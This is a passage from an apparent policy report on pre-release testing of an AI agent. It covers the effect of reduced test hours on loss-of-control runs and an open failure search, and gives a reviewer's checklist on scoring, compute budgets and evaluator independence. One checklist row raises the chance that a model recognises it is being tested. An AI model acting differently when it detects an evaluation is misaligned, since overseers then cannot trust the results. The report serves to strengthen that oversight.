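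The loss-of-control tests show the effect of set-up time. Of the original 180 hours, the joint test took 20, set-up took 40 and the 300 runs took 120. With only 100 hours, the joint test and set-up would still take 60, leaving 40 hours for 100 runs. If none of those runs failed, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent.

The effect on the open search is larger. Classifying and reproducing failures takes 33 hours, leaving 37 hours for about 440 runs. A failure that occurs once in 500 runs would have a 59 per cent chance of appearing, down from 98 per cent. In the earlier example, the estimate was still 1.5 per cent after 800 runs, so this search would probably run out of hours before meeting the stopping rule.

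A shorter list therefore provides much weaker evidence for the same release. The regulator should then allow only a smaller release, with tools in English only and no permission to alter data. The developer could add languages and permissions as it paid for the missing tests. If the regulator allowed the full release, customers would be using the agent in 11 languages in which nobody outside the company had tested it.

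### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who didn't write the list should review it before testing starts and check the results afterwards. Several of the questions below draw on OpenAI's playbook and on *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. The network advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to check automatic scoring against human judgement. OpenAI notes that raising the computing budget tenfold improved results in one set of AISI's hacking tests by up to 59 per cent, so a score can depend as much on the budget as on the model.

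The question about independence matters because evaluators often depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential information in its reports but not remove unfavourable findings. That rule is a reasonable minimum for a required test.

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
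|---|---|
| What decision depends on each test? | The developer would release the model whatever the score |
| When did the regulator fix the scoring and the action rule? | Either one changed after the first results came in |
| Could more attempts or computing raise the score? | Scores were still rising at the largest budget, but the evaluators call them the model's limit |
| Has a person checked the automatic scoring? | Nobody can say how often the judge model and a human reader disagree |
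| Do the fitted tests match the product? | Every test uses English and an account that can't change anything |
| Could the model have seen the tasks or recognised the test? | The regulator withheld no tasks, or nobody looked for signs of recognition |
| Why did the open search end? | The hours ran out, or the evaluators merged failure types until the estimate fell below the line |
| What did the regulator leave for later? | The second phase has no date, or nothing happens if the developer misses it |
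| Who could change the evaluators' findings? | The developer can remove a result for reasons other than confidentiality or safety |
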